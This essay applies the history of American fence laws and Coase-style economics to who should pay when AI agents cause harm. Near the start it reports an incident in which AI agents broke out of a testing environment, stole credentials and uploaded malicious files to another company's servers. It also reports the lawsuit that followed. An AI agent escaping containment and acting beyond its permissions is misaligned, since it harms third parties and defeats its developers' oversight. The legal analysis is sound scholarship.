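# Open-Range and Fence-In Livestock Laws as a Precedent for AI Liability

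## The two fence rules and how American law moved between them

Fence laws determine who bears the loss when livestock wander onto someone else's land and damage what grows there. All 50 American states have laws on whether animals may roam freely or must be confined, according to the farming magazine Ag Proud. Legislators, judges and voters have reversed those laws more than once since the first English colonies. That history is relevant to deciding who should contain an AI agent and who should pay when it does damage.

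Courts have long had to decide which party bears the loss when a neighbour's unfenced cow walks into a farmer's unfenced cornfield and eats the corn. The farmer could have prevented this by fencing the crop, or the neighbour by fencing in the cow.

A well-publicised instance of the new problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI models broke out of a testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed it as "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI that September. The group alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, stole credentials and uploaded malicious files, as reported in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).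 Both companies could have built better barriers, OpenAI around its test and Hugging Face around its servers.

A cow usually has one owner, but several parties can be involved with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human direction. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts the agent into service, and the user gives it a task. A third party, such as Hugging Face, is a person or organisation that the agent harms but that did not build, deploy or use it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for harm outside contracts. The plaintiff in the Hugging Face case does not have to choose between them, because the complaint describes OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over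 Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

American law has had two basic rules for livestock, both defined in Centner (1997), *Reforming Outdated Fence Law Provisions*. Under a fence-in rule, also called closed range, a herd law or a stock law, the livestock owner must keep the animals in and pays for crop damage even if the crops were unfenced. Under a fence-out rule, or open range, the crop owner must fence livestock out and usually cannot recover for damage to unfenced land. The plaintiff in the OpenAI suit takes a fence-in position, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

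The names of these rules can mislead. In nineteenth-century Kansas, a "fence law" was a fence-out rule, which put the burden of fencing on farmers. A "herd law" was a fence-in rule, though a stockman could comply by hiring herders instead of building a fence. "Open range" is also a legal term and reveals little about how ranchers keep their cattle. The law professor Robert Ellickson studied neighbours in Shasta County, California, to test the economist Ronald Coase's parable of a rancher and a farmer. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) reports that most ranchers in the county's open-range areas kept their herds behind fences anyway.

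### From English strict liability to the open range

Before the Norman Conquest, English law made cultivators responsible for fencing, but by 1600, before any colonist left for America, the responsibility lay with the owners of the animals, according to Karsten (1998), in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*. The developed English rule was strict liability, which meant that owners had to pay for harm however careful they had been. The English judge Colin Blackburn restated it in 1866, in the case that became *Rylands v Fletcher*, saying that an owner must keep cattle in "at his peril". The rule covered the grass that the animals ate and trampled, but not a kick or a goring, unless the owner already knew that the animal tended to attack people.

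Most colonists dropped this rule. They had plenty of woodland for grazing and few planted fields, and they wanted their herds to grow. Centner recounts that Massachusetts ordered its people in 1647 to keep a sufficient fence around their cornfields, and that a court there found in 1662 that owners of badly fenced land should bear the damage from straying animals. Crop owners, rather than livestock owners, now bore the cost of fencing and the losses if there was no fence.

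The colonists did not apply the new rule to everyone. Algonquin farmers had little experience of tame grazing animals and no custom of fencing against them. The governments of Massachusetts, Plymouth and Virginia therefore required settlers either to keep their hogs and cattle off Native fields or to help fence the fields by felling trees, sharpening rails and digging post holes. A Native community that accepted the help had to maintain the fence afterwards, and could sue over damaged corn only if it could show that the animals had got in through no fault of its own. Karsten sees the arrangement as a sensible way to keep the peace. It is also an early case of lawmakers excusing people from fencing out because they lacked the means.

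After independence, many states wrote fence-out rules into statute, and in others judges found that custom had already established them. Missouri's Open Range Act dates from 1808 (Calvert 1967, *Fencing Laws in Missouri*). California's legislature adopted the rule statewide in 1850. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Seeley v. Peters* (1848) that the English rule had never applied in Illinois. The judges reasoned that the prairie was enormous, timber for fences was scarce, and enough grass for thousands of cattle would rot if settlers could not graze their animals on it (Dolan 1999, *Examining the Viability of Another Lord of Yesterday*).

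The United States Supreme Court took much the same view of the West in *Buford v. Houtz* (1890). Cattle ranchers who owned alternate squares of land in a checkerboard with federal land asked the court, in effect, to apply the English rule and stop sheep herders from crossing their squares with more than 200,000 sheep. The court refused. It found that Congress, by long tolerating grazing on unfenced public land, had given everyone an implied licence to graze there.

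Ellickson concludes that fencing out was the dominant American rule of the nineteenth century, particularly in the Northern states, although popular accounts treat open range as a western peculiarity. He relies on W. Thornton's 1892 treatise on railroad fences, in which Thornton counted 21 states with fencing-out regimes and 13 that followed the English rule. The Union then had 44 states, so Thornton's figures do not cover all of them, and they date from the middle of a period of change in the law.

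Dolan, by contrast, says that most eastern states always held livestock owners strictly liable and that as many as five made an exception for a time. Ellickson has the better evidence. Dolan cites a single Illinois decision both for the list of states that never left the English rule and for the fact that Illinois allowed open range until 1871. The list includes New Jersey, but according to a nineteenth-century lawyer's notes, *Fence Laws of Fifteen States*, New Jersey's statutes did not make the owner of trespassing animals liable if the fence around the land fell short of the legal standard.

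### The return to fence-in

As land filled up, the law moved back toward requiring owners to restrain their livestock. According to the public broadcaster Prairie Public (2022), farmers usually became more numerous and influential and then demanded that stockmen restrain their animals, as settlers in Dakota did with the Herd Law of 1871. The Illinois legislature restored the English rule the same year, and Missouri passed a Closed Range Act in 1883. According to the publisher's summary of Kantor's *Politics and Property Rights*, agricultural reformers in the South campaigned for stock laws after the Civil War, in Georgia through local votes, and the range was closing by the end of the century.

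Most of the change happened in the later nineteenth century, though Massachusetts judges had begun reviving the English rules early in the century. Iowa's legislature did not act until 1924, and Georgia's did not act until the 1950s.

Each of these laws shifted the cost of fencing and the risk of loss from the crop owner to the livestock owner. The shift is easy to get backwards, partly because the phrase "closing the range" refers to land rather than to the stockman, who lost the freedom to let animals wander without paying for the damage. *Miller v. Parvin* (1922) quotes an earlier Kansas case that describes the order of events. The common law held the animals' owner wholly responsible. The fencing act then required the neighbour to protect himself "up to a certain point" by building a fence. The herd law removed that requirement and restored the common law.

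Kansas also adopted several rules between the two, which Peters traces in *Herd Laws in Kansas*. The territorial legislature adopted a fence-out rule in 1855. It worked tolerably by day, when farmers in the field could drive stray animals away, but badly after dark, when nobody was watching. In 1864 legislators therefore let each county adopt a night herd law, which made stockmen confine their animals at night only. The judges in *St. Louis & San Francisco Railway Co. v. Mossman* later described the law's effect in one township, where the owner of a mule had to keep it from running at large at night but not by day. For pigs, legislators reversed the rule altogether. A hog law of 1868 applied across the state, but any township could vote to opt out, and ten signatures were enough to force the vote.

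General herd laws followed in 1870 and 1871, but only for counties that the legislature named. The state supreme court struck them down in *Darling v. Rodgers* (1871) because the Kansas constitution required equal treatment of counties. Justice David Brewer also worried that if one county required farmers to fence and the next required stockmen to restrain their herds, people on either side of the line could each wait for the other, and nobody would build a fence.

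In 1872 the legislature responded with a general form of local option, a state law that lets each county or district choose its own fence rule. County commissioners anywhere in Kansas could now adopt the herd law. This did not address Brewer's boundary problem, but the Supreme Court of Kansas still accepted it in 1873 because every county had the same choice, and confirmed the point two years later in *Keyes v. Snyder*. However, Peters notes that the judges rejected Morris County's attempt to let each township decide for itself.

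By 1875, about half the counties had fence laws and the rest had herd laws (Sanchez and Nugent, 2000, *Fence Laws vs. Herd Laws*). An owner's liability could therefore change when a steer crossed a county line.

The Kansas pattern fits Prairie Public's succession only loosely. The older, more densely settled counties in the east, where timber was plentiful, mostly kept fence-out. The new counties just west of the Flint Hills, in the middle of the state, adopted the herd law first. A newspaper editor in Doniphan County explained in 1872 that frontier settlers had neither the money nor the timber to fence, and could not raise crops at all if cattle ran loose. So the price of a fence mattered as well as the number of farmers. The herd law became the statewide rule in 1929, and Peters finds that people had largely stopped arguing about it by then.

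California kept a patchwork of the two rules for longer. Its legislature passed at least fourteen fencing statutes for particular counties between 1863 and 1878, most of them to close the range. In the Estray Act of 1915 (an "estray" is a stray animal in law), the legislature adopted the English rule for most of the state but left six thinly populated northern counties open. In 1945 it let the elected board of one of the six, Shasta County, close the range area by area. A 1981 county map showed 28 separate areas that the board had closed. Some other counties opened range that had been closed. Calaveras County opened its whole range in 1940, closed it by referendum in 1967, and reopened one townsite in 1975.

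### What a lawful fence did

Under a fence-out rule, a farmer could regain the right to compensation for crop damage by building a lawful fence, meaning one that met a standard set by statute. Under Kansas's act of 1859, the owner of an animal that broke into an enclosure "of the hight and sufficiency aforesaid" had to pay the true value of the damage. The farmer could hold the animal until the owner paid that sum, the cost of its feed and the costs of the suit. A local history from Rush County, Kansas, reprints the section.

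The standards were very specific. Kansas's wire-fence act of 1860, which the same history reprints, required:

- a height of at least four and a half feet
- posts two feet deep and no more than nine feet apart
- three strands of number nine wire, with rollers and levers to keep them tight

A post-and-plank fence in Kansas had to be four feet high, according to a court decision noted by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes. California's early statutes accepted a stone wall of four and a half feet, a rail fence of five and a half feet or a five-foot hedge. The state's barbed-wire standard shows that a statute can lag behind ordinary good practice for decades. Essentially unchanged since 1919, it calls for three tightly stretched wires on firm posts no more than 16½ feet apart, with one wire at least four feet above the ground. Ellickson calls it obsolete because Shasta County cattlemen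 customarily string at least four wires.

Because the definition of a lawful fence was precise, a neighbour could check a fence with a measuring stick. It is much harder to tell whether someone has taken "reasonable care", the test in negligence law, under which a person pays only for harm caused by a failure to take such care. Once an animal got through or over a lawful fence, the livestock owner was strictly liable, so the farmer did not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

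A farmer who built a fence below the standard could also be liable for injuries to animals that ran into it. In *Loveland v. Gardner*, an 1889 California case, the owner of horses hurt on a badly stretched barbed-wire fence could recover damages from the man who had put it up.

Under the same design for computer systems, a third party could claim damages from an AI agent's developer or deployer without proving fault if it had met a published security standard. Otherwise, it would bear its own loss.

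### Liability that survived on the open range

Even where a landowner had no lawful fence, a livestock owner could not deliberately use the land as pasture. The United States Supreme Court said so in *Lazarus v. Phelps* (1894), four years after *Buford*, and applied the point to federal forest land in *Light v. United States* (1911). State courts agreed but differed over how much intent they required. Arizona and Colorado required that the owner had driven his animals over the boundary, while in Utah it was enough that he had left them where they were substantially certain to cross it. A Colorado statute also treats a rancher as a trespasser if he stocks land with more animals than it can properly support, since hungry cattle will go onto neighboring land to graze.

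The open-range rule never covered some species. California's open-range statute excludes goats and swine, so their owners are strictly liable everywhere in the state. Pigs root up whole gardens, and as early as 1633 a Massachusetts ordinance let any man kill swine that came into his corn. On open range today, an owner may also have to pay if a particular animal is known to be diseased, aggressive or "breachy", meaning given to breaking through fences, according to Ag Proud's *Trouble outside the fence*.

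Put together, California's rules as Ellickson describes them give these results:

| What happened | Open range | Closed range |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle stray onto unfenced land | The landowner bears the loss | The livestock owner pays |
| Cattle break through a lawful fence | The livestock owner pays | The livestock owner pays |
| The owner herds cattle onto unfenced land | The livestock owner pays | The livestock owner pays |
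| Goats or pigs stray onto unfenced land | The livestock owner pays | The livestock owner pays |
| Straying livestock kill the landowner's animals | The livestock owner pays | The livestock owner pays |

The two regimes differ only in the first row. That difference mattered a great deal to a farmer who could not afford a fence, but the "open" and "closed" rules were more alike than their names suggest.

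Lawyers have disagreed about how much liability a fence-out statute removes. William Prosser, who wrote a standard American handbook on torts, thought it removed only strict liability, so a farmer without a lawful fence could still recover from a careless cattleman. Ellickson reads the California cases as holding that even a negligent owner owed nothing for damage to unfenced land unless the trespass was intentional. Anyone who proposes a fence-out rule for AI agents would have to say which version they mean. Under Prosser's version, a deployer that was careless about containment (the measures that keep an agent from acting where it has no permission to act) would still be liable to a third party with poor security, while under California's it would not.

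### Fence viewers, strays and the ban on killing

Evidence of damage disappears quickly, because trampled grass grows back and eaten corn leaves little to measure. Many states relied on fence viewers, local people with authority to judge whether a fence was good enough, value the damage, or divide the cost of a boundary fence between neighbours. New York, Maine, Wisconsin and Kansas used them in the nineteenth century. Vermont also had fence viewers decide whether a fence was sufficient. Washington State's statute requires "three reliable, disinterested parties and practical farmers" to assess the damage within five days of the trespass. Kansas still gives fence viewers a role in deciding whether an electric fence counts as legal, according to Omnilex's *Chapter 29 — Fences*, a copy of the state's fence statutes.

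A landowner with a valid claim could also seize the animals, a right that comes from old English law. In California, the landowner takes in the strays, cares for them properly, notifies the state's Director of Agriculture and bills the owner for their keep and the damage. If the owner does not settle, the animals can be sold to cover the debt. On open range, only a landowner with a lawful fence may seize animals. Seizure gives the landowner security for payment without a lawsuit, but it suits people who already have pens and feed. Dolan found that Oregon's agriculture department received four or five complaints a week about trespassing livestock, while landowners brought only ten to twelve sales a year.

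Driving the animals off with reasonable force is also lawful, within limits. In 1836 a New Hampshire court made a man pay for eight sheep that died after he drove the flock three miles away.

Killing strays is generally unlawful under both rules. In Mendocino County, California, which was closed range, a fruit-grower shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without first warning their owner. He was convicted of maliciously maiming animals, although he would have had a good claim for damages. In October 1996 Patrick Shipsey, a doctor in eastern Oregon, shot eight of a neighbour's cattle on land where he was trying to restore a creek. He had built five miles of fence, and by his account cattle had got in about fifteen times. He was convicted on eleven felony counts of criminal mischief and served two weeks. There have been exceptions, mostly for pigs, but even those had limits. Montreal once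 allowed people to kill pigs they found in their fields, but in 1687, after the pigs' owners complained, it limited them to killing one at a time.

### Open-range law today

Most states now require livestock owners to keep their animals in. Dolan's 1999 survey found some form of open-range law in nine western states besides Oregon: Idaho, Washington, California, Montana, Utah, New Mexico, Texas, Arizona and Wyoming. Such lists depend on how one classifies states with mixed rules. Dolan's includes Utah, which Centner cites for a statewide fence-in rule that counties may depart from, and California, most of which has been closed range since 1915.

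Nearly all of these states mix the two rules. Texas is open range by default, but local voters can adopt a stock law for particular species in all or part of a county, according to a Texas A&M guide (2022). Arizona has "no-fence districts", where landowners need not fence livestock out. Elsewhere in the state, the owner of a small parcel inside a large ranch must build the legal fence, so the rancher doesn't have to fence every parcel, according to the University of Arizona Cooperative Extension. North Dakota was part of the territory that passed the Herd Law of 1871, and its general rule is fence-in. But its counties may designate "grazing areas" where livestock owners are not liable for crop damage, according to the law firm Fredrikson.

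Road accidents follow separate rules. A fence rule written to protect crops fits them poorly, because a driver cannot fence a cow out of the road. In Idaho, an owner whose cow wanders onto a road in open range is not liable for the wrecked car or the injured driver. Elsewhere in the state, a collision raises only an inference that the owner was negligent, which he can rebut by showing that he made reasonable efforts to keep the animal in. Arizona's courts have held that owners owe motorists a duty of care even on open range. Texas law forbids owners from knowingly letting livestock roam along state and US highways, even in counties that are otherwise open.

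Kansas changed its law again in 1986. The legislature required all domestic animals to be kept behind a lawful fence, which is the fence-in duty, and in the same section replaced strict liability for animal trespass with ordinary negligence. A Kansas farmer no longer has to fence cattle out, but if a neighbour's cattle escape without anyone being careless and eat the crop, the farmer bears the loss.

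## Economic theory on who should build the fence

Before 1960, most economists thought that a business that damaged its neighbours should have to pay for the damage, through either liability or a tax. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that these remedies often led to bad results, and used straying cattle as an example. He called the harm reciprocal, because straying cattle hurt the farmer but a rule against straying hurts the rancher. If some straying is inevitable, people can have more meat only by giving up some crops, and the right choice depends on what each is worth.

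### Coase's rancher and farmer

Coase imagined one rancher and one farmer with no fence between them. Fencing the farmer's property would cost $9 a year, and the crop sells for $1 a ton. The damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Crop lost per year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose first that the rancher must pay for the damage, as under a fence-in rule. A third steer raises his yearly bill from $3 to $6, so he adds it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. A fourth would raise the bill to $10. A $9 fence is cheaper than that, so a rancher who wants four or more steers will pay for one, unless dogs or herdsmen would control the cattle for less. With three steers or fewer, it is cheaper to leave the boundary open and pay for the crops.

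Now suppose the rancher owes nothing, as when cattle stray onto unfenced land under a fence-out rule. If the rancher has three steers, the farmer loses $6 a year and would pay up to $3 to have the third one gone, up to $5 to have only one left, and up to $6 to have none. A rancher who keeps the third steer therefore gives up $3 he could have had from the farmer. This costs him as much as a $3 damages bill would, so he keeps the steer in the same circumstances as he would if he were liable. With a larger herd, the farmer would offer no more than $9, because he could build the fence himself for that sum.

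This result became known as the Coase theorem. Ellickson describes its strongest form as the claim that a change in the liability rule has no effect on how people use resources if transaction costs are zero. Transaction costs are the costs of learning the rule, finding the other parties, bargaining with them and enforcing the bargain. The rule still affects who is richer, because it determines whether the rancher pays the farmer or the farmer pays the rancher.

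A bargain can also take land out of cultivation. In another of Coase's examples, a crop worth $12 costs $10 to grow, and a neighbour's cattle begin eating $3 of it each year. If the rancher pays for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and has no reason to stop planting, even though the surviving crop is worth only $9, less than it cost to grow. The rancher would gain by paying the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Without such a bargain, making ranchers pay for all damage would keep too much land under crops.

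### Why bargains fail

The argument holds only if the law first settles who has the right, since otherwise the parties have nothing to trade, and if they can bargain at no cost. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that this second condition requires everyone to have perfect knowledge and nothing to stand in the way of a deal.

They also deny that the outcome would always be the same under either rule. Whoever holds the right is richer, and richer people may be willing to pay more for what they want. The parties would still bargain until no mutual gains remained, but the amount of noise or the number of cattle might depend on who held the right. This matters less for two businesses seeking profit than for a family that keeps a garden for pleasure.

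Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they won't make one, and the legal rule determines what happens. Coase considered alternatives to bargaining. One owner could buy both the ranch and the farm and decide for both, or the government could regulate. Sometimes the cheapest course is to do nothing about the harm.

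Even two neighbours may fail to agree. Ellickson notes that several of Coase's colleagues at Chicago assumed in the 1960s that bargaining between two parties cost almost nothing. By the 1980s, the usual view was that two people who can deal only with each other may each hold out for better terms until the deal is lost. Coase had noticed that a rancher might threaten to enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay him more, but he thought this would not affect the final outcome. Scholars have since tested his prediction with county data, while Ellickson found in interviews that neighbours relied on informal norms instead of trading legal rights.

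### The cheapest cost avoider

If people often cannot bargain around a bad rule, lawmakers need to start with a good one. Calabresi and Melamed recommend putting the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 and the other can do so by spending 20. Only the first should act, because a second precaution would be wasted.

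When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that could most easily correct a mistake by finding whoever can prevent the harm more cheaply and paying them to do so.

Courts have less to work out under this approach than under negligence. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. A court that applies this test must estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed replacing it with a strict-liability test based on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Under their test, a court can leave the weighing of costs to the party best placed to do it.

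Judges in open-range cases reasoned similarly long before economists named the idea. *Liability for Damages Caused by Escaped Livestock* reports that the Colorado Supreme Court rejected the English rule in *Morris v. Fraker* (1880) because the state's soil and climate drove cattle to search for water and made them very hard to fence in. In *Lazarus v. Phelps*, the US Supreme Court attributed Texas's fence-out statute to the "vast areas of land" in the newer western states. When a few farms are scattered over a huge range, fencing the farms takes far less wire or timber than fencing in the cattle. As farms multiply, fencing in the cattle eventually takes less.

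### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a fence costs $100 a mile each year. Each farm needs two miles of fence to keep cattle out, at $200 a year. Fencing in the only local herd would take 12 miles, at $1,200 a year, and the rancher would also lose $2,000 a year in free grazing. The total of $3,200 is the same however many farms there are.

| Farms | Cost of fencing cattle out | Cost of fencing cattle in | Cheaper rule |
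|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,000 | $3,200 | Fence-out, by $2,200 |
| 16 | $3,200 | $3,200 | Equal |
| 40 | $8,000 | $3,200 | Fence-in, by $4,800 |

If it costs $200 to fence a farm and $3,200 to fence in the rancher's herd, a fence-out rule, which leaves the fencing to farmers, is cheaper with fewer than 16 farms, and a fence-in rule is cheaper with more. Suppose that 40 farmers still live under a fence-out rule. If bargaining were free, they would pay the rancher to fence his herd. He would want at least $3,200, or $80 from each farmer, and each farmer would save the $200 cost of a fence. But if bargaining costs $150 per farmer, the deal would cost $6,000 to arrange and save only $4,800 after the rancher is paid. The farmers would therefore keep fencing their own land, so the legal rule would determine who builds the fences.

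On the same figures, farmers could afford to bargain their way out of a fence-out rule only if there were more than 64 of them. A rancher under a fence-in rule could afford to buy the right to let his herd roam only from nine or fewer farmers. With 10 to 64 farmers, whichever rule the law imposes will stay in force, even if it is the more expensive one.

The number of farms above which fence-in is cheaper also depends on the price of fencing. It falls from 16 to 11 at $200 a mile and rises to 26 at $50 a mile. This may help explain why the timber-poor counties of Kansas adopted the herd law first, especially as stockmen there could use herders instead of fences.

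This simplified example assumes that every farmer builds a fence, although some would rather lose part of a crop. It also assumes that every farm needs two miles of fence. *Externalities from Roaming Livestock* (Centner and Griffin, 1998) observes that a new farm in ranching country usually adds to the boundary between crops and cattle because it is less likely to border another farm. Adjacent farms need less fence each, so if farms cluster together, the true tipping point would be higher than 16.

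### Property rules and liability rules

Once courts or legislatures have decided who holds a right, they must decide how to protect it. Under what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right without permission, but must pay an amount that a court or other public body sets.

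Ellickson applies this distinction to cattle. On open range a property rule protects the rancher, because a farmer who wants the herd off unfenced land has to buy the rancher's agreement. Closing the range protects the farmer with a liability rule, under which the rancher can in practice let his animals eat the crop if he pays for it. Neither rule fits exactly. A farmer on closed range can sometimes get an injunction, a court order to stop the trespass, which gives him something closer to a property rule. The rancher's right on open range is also weaker than ordinary property, because a farmer can end it without his consent by building a lawful fence. A Texas court, quoted by the Supreme Court in *Lazarus*, said of a man whose stock grazed on someone else's range that "he asserted no right in the land, and acquired none."

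The choice matters most when many people are involved. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park, $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. The park may still never open, because some owners will hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus and some residents will understate what the park is worth to them, hoping others will pay. If the government can take the land at a set price and tax the residents for it, neither tactic works.

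The same two problems would arise in the invented example. All 40 farmers would benefit from a fenced herd, even those who refused to contribute, so each would be tempted to let the others pay. Under a fence-in rule with only five farms, the rancher would gain by letting his cattle roam and paying the farmers to fence. If each farmer had a veto, the last one to sign could demand most of the gain. If farmers had only a right to damages, the rancher could refuse that demand and pay for the crops his cattle destroyed.

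The case for liability rules is even stronger for accidents, because drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. But a court may set damages too low. Centner and Griffin argue that ordinary damages leave out any special value that land has for its owner, and that a farmer may never be compensated for the time and trouble of pursuing a claim.

### How many cattle to keep

Coase's rancher decided both how many steers to keep and how to contain them. Economists call the first choice his activity level and the second his level of care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) showed that liability rules affect the two differently. Under negligence, people who take reasonable care pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so they have no reason to consider how often they take the risk. Under strict liability they pay for that harm too, so they cut back when an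 activity does more damage than it is worth to them.

Shavell's 2002 text illustrates this with a repeatable activity. Each time, reasonable care costs 3 and leaves an expected harm of 10.

| Repetition | Added benefit to the person | Benefit minus care | Benefit minus care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| Second | 20 | 17 | 7 |
| Third | 9 | 6 | −4 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1 | −11 |

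Society does best if the person stops at two. A strictly liable person stops there, because the last column is also the person's own gain. Under negligence, the person goes on to three, because the third time still brings a gain of 6 after the cost of care, and someone else bears the harm. With no liability, the person takes no care and continues to four.

For businesses, the effect works through prices. If taxi firms must pay for every pedestrian their drivers hit, fares go up and people take fewer rides. The negligence standard that Kansas adopted in 1986 has the weakness Shavell describes, since a careful rancher there can add to the herd without paying for the extra crops it eats. This weakness matters more if cattle do a lot of damage even when their owner is careful.

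Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Under that requirement, a dangerous technology could become exempt from strict liability just by becoming common. Livestock law departed from this pattern, since most states returned to strict liability for cattle even though cattle were about as common as any source of harm in the nineteenth-century countryside.

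Strict liability, in turn, fails to restrain the victim's activity. A farmer who is paid in full for every eaten crop has no reason to plant less beside a large herd, as in Coase's $12 example. Shavell proved that no liability rule can correct both sides' activity levels at once, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other cannot make both bear it. Lawmakers therefore must decide whose activity it is more important to restrain, or add another tool such as a tax.

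### When both sides can take precautions

The search for a cheapest cost avoider assumes that one party's precaution is enough. Shavell warns that this can mislead, because in most accidents both sides should do something. He gives an example in which an accident would cost 100 and has a 15 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes care. Care by the injurer costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 per cent. Care by the victim costs 2 and lowers it to 12 per cent. If both take care, it falls to 6 per cent. The rules then produce these results:

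| Rule | Who takes care | Cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Victim only | 14 |
| Strict liability | Injurer only | 13 |
| Strict liability, but careless victims get nothing | Both | 11 |
| Negligence | Both | 11 |

Under plain strict liability, the victim recovers everything and so does not spend the 2 on care. The third rule adds a defence of contributory negligence, so victims who failed to take reasonable care bear their own losses. Under negligence, the injurer takes care to avoid liability, so the victim bears the loss and has a reason to take care too.

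A fence-out rule works like the third rule, with a lawful fence as the care required of the farmer. This works well if the farmer's fence is worth its cost. If it isn't, as with the 40 farms above, the law makes farmers spend money on the wrong precaution. Once one side has a sound fence, a second fence adds little protection, so the idea of a cheapest cost avoider works well enough for fencing alone. Other precautions are divided more evenly between the two sides. A rancher can pen a known fence-breaker. A farmer can drive off strays or grow a crop that cattle damage less, but has little reason to do either under a plain fence-in rule.

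Courts also need a lot of information to set these standards. How much care a victim should take depends on what the injurer could do instead and what that would cost. Courts cannot reconstruct some kinds of care afterwards, such as how often a driver looked in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. A negligence rule encourages only the precautions that a court can check, while strict liability gives injurers a reason to take the others too. Victims, by contrast, take more of their own unseen precautions if they expect to bear the loss.

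### Why the better rule can change

Centner and Griffin built a model of fence laws. The rancher chooses how many animals to keep. The neighbour chooses how intensively to farm and, under fence-out, how much fence to build. Switching to fence-in makes the rancher pay for both the fencing and the damage. The rancher then keeps fewer animals, and farming becomes profitable on some land where it wasn't before.

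They conclude that both rules are Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can gain from a switch between them without someone else losing. Because this standard doesn't favor either rule, they use a looser one, under which a switch is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. By this standard, fence-out is generally better where ranching dominates, and fence-in is generally better where farming does. An area that begins with fence-out may need to switch as farms, recreation or conservation become more valuable.

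The looser test does not require anyone to pay the compensation. In the invented example, a switch to fence-in at 40 farms saves the farmers $8,000 and costs the rancher $3,200. The switch passes the test even if the rancher gets nothing and goes out of business. Centner and Griffin accept that lawmakers should consider such hardship when they decide when to make the switch. Shavell responds to such worries by arguing that taxes and transfers can redistribute income more directly than liability rules can, though he concedes that governments may not use them that way.

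Several states require neighbours to share the cost of a fence. Centner and Griffin argue that this is inefficient, because someone who decides how much to build but pays only part of the cost will build too much. They also think courts could strike down an old fence-out or cost-sharing law that no longer serves a public purpose, and cite the Vermont case *Choquette v. Perrault* (1989).

They conclude that neither rule is always better, but add that fence-out is generally not preferable because it denies landowners a liability claim. These conclusions are not fully consistent. The first follows more directly from their model, which compares total profits, so the answer depends on local conditions.

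### What the theory asks about a new technology

The first step in applying the theory to a technology such as AI agents would be to identify who can prevent the harm cheaply. This requires comparing the total cost of protecting everyone exposed to the agents with the cost of containing the agents at their source. The answer may change as the technology spreads, as it did at the sixteenth farm.

The next question is how many parties have to bargain, and whether they can find each other beforehand. Developers, deployers and users already deal with one another and can divide risks by contract. Shavell's 1980 article shows that liability matters less between a business and its customers if the customers know the risks. Diners who knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them would avoid the dangerous ones, so restaurants would handle food carefully to keep their customers. A third party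 has no such contract and may never have heard of the AI agent that harms it, so the legal rule is likely to determine who pays.

Finally, lawmakers would need to ask whether both sides can reduce the harm by taking care. If the owner of a computer system can cheaply limit the damage from a stray AI agent, a rule that compensates every victim in full gives that owner too little reason to do so. Lawmakers would also need to know which side's precautions a court could check afterwards, because a negligence standard cannot enforce precautions that leave no evidence.

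## What county and census comparisons show

The Coase theorem implies that if bargaining cost nothing, closing the range would change who paid for eaten crops but not how much land farmers planted. American counties switched rules at different times, so researchers can see how farming changed when they did. The main difficulty is that many counties chose their own rule, through commissioners in Kansas and local votes in Georgia during the period Kantor studied. Counties with many crop farmers were more likely to adopt a fence-in law, so counties with the law could have more farmland than others even if it had no effect.

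### California wheat and Alabama cotton

In *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, Vogel (1987) counted at least 150 laws passed by California's legislature between 1851 and 1890 that changed the rules on straying cattle in farmers' favour. Over the same period, wheat spread through the valleys and ranchers moved their cattle into the foothills. Vogel tested statistically whether crop output rose with the legal changes, and every clear effect he found was positive.

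He thought bargaining had failed partly because a farmer under the fence-out rule had to deal with every rancher whose cattle might reach his land. If nine of ten ranchers agreed to keep their herds away, the tenth herd could still eat the wheat, and the farmer would have paid the other nine for nothing. Under a fence-in rule, a rancher had to deal only with the farmers his own cattle were likely to reach, and each agreement helped him even if he made no others.

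Vogel concluded that the Coase theorem does not hold in general. His evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, because the theorem assumes costless bargaining and the bargaining he describes was expensive. Wheat growers who were already prospering could also have pressed for the laws, so it is hard to tell whether the laws caused their prosperity.

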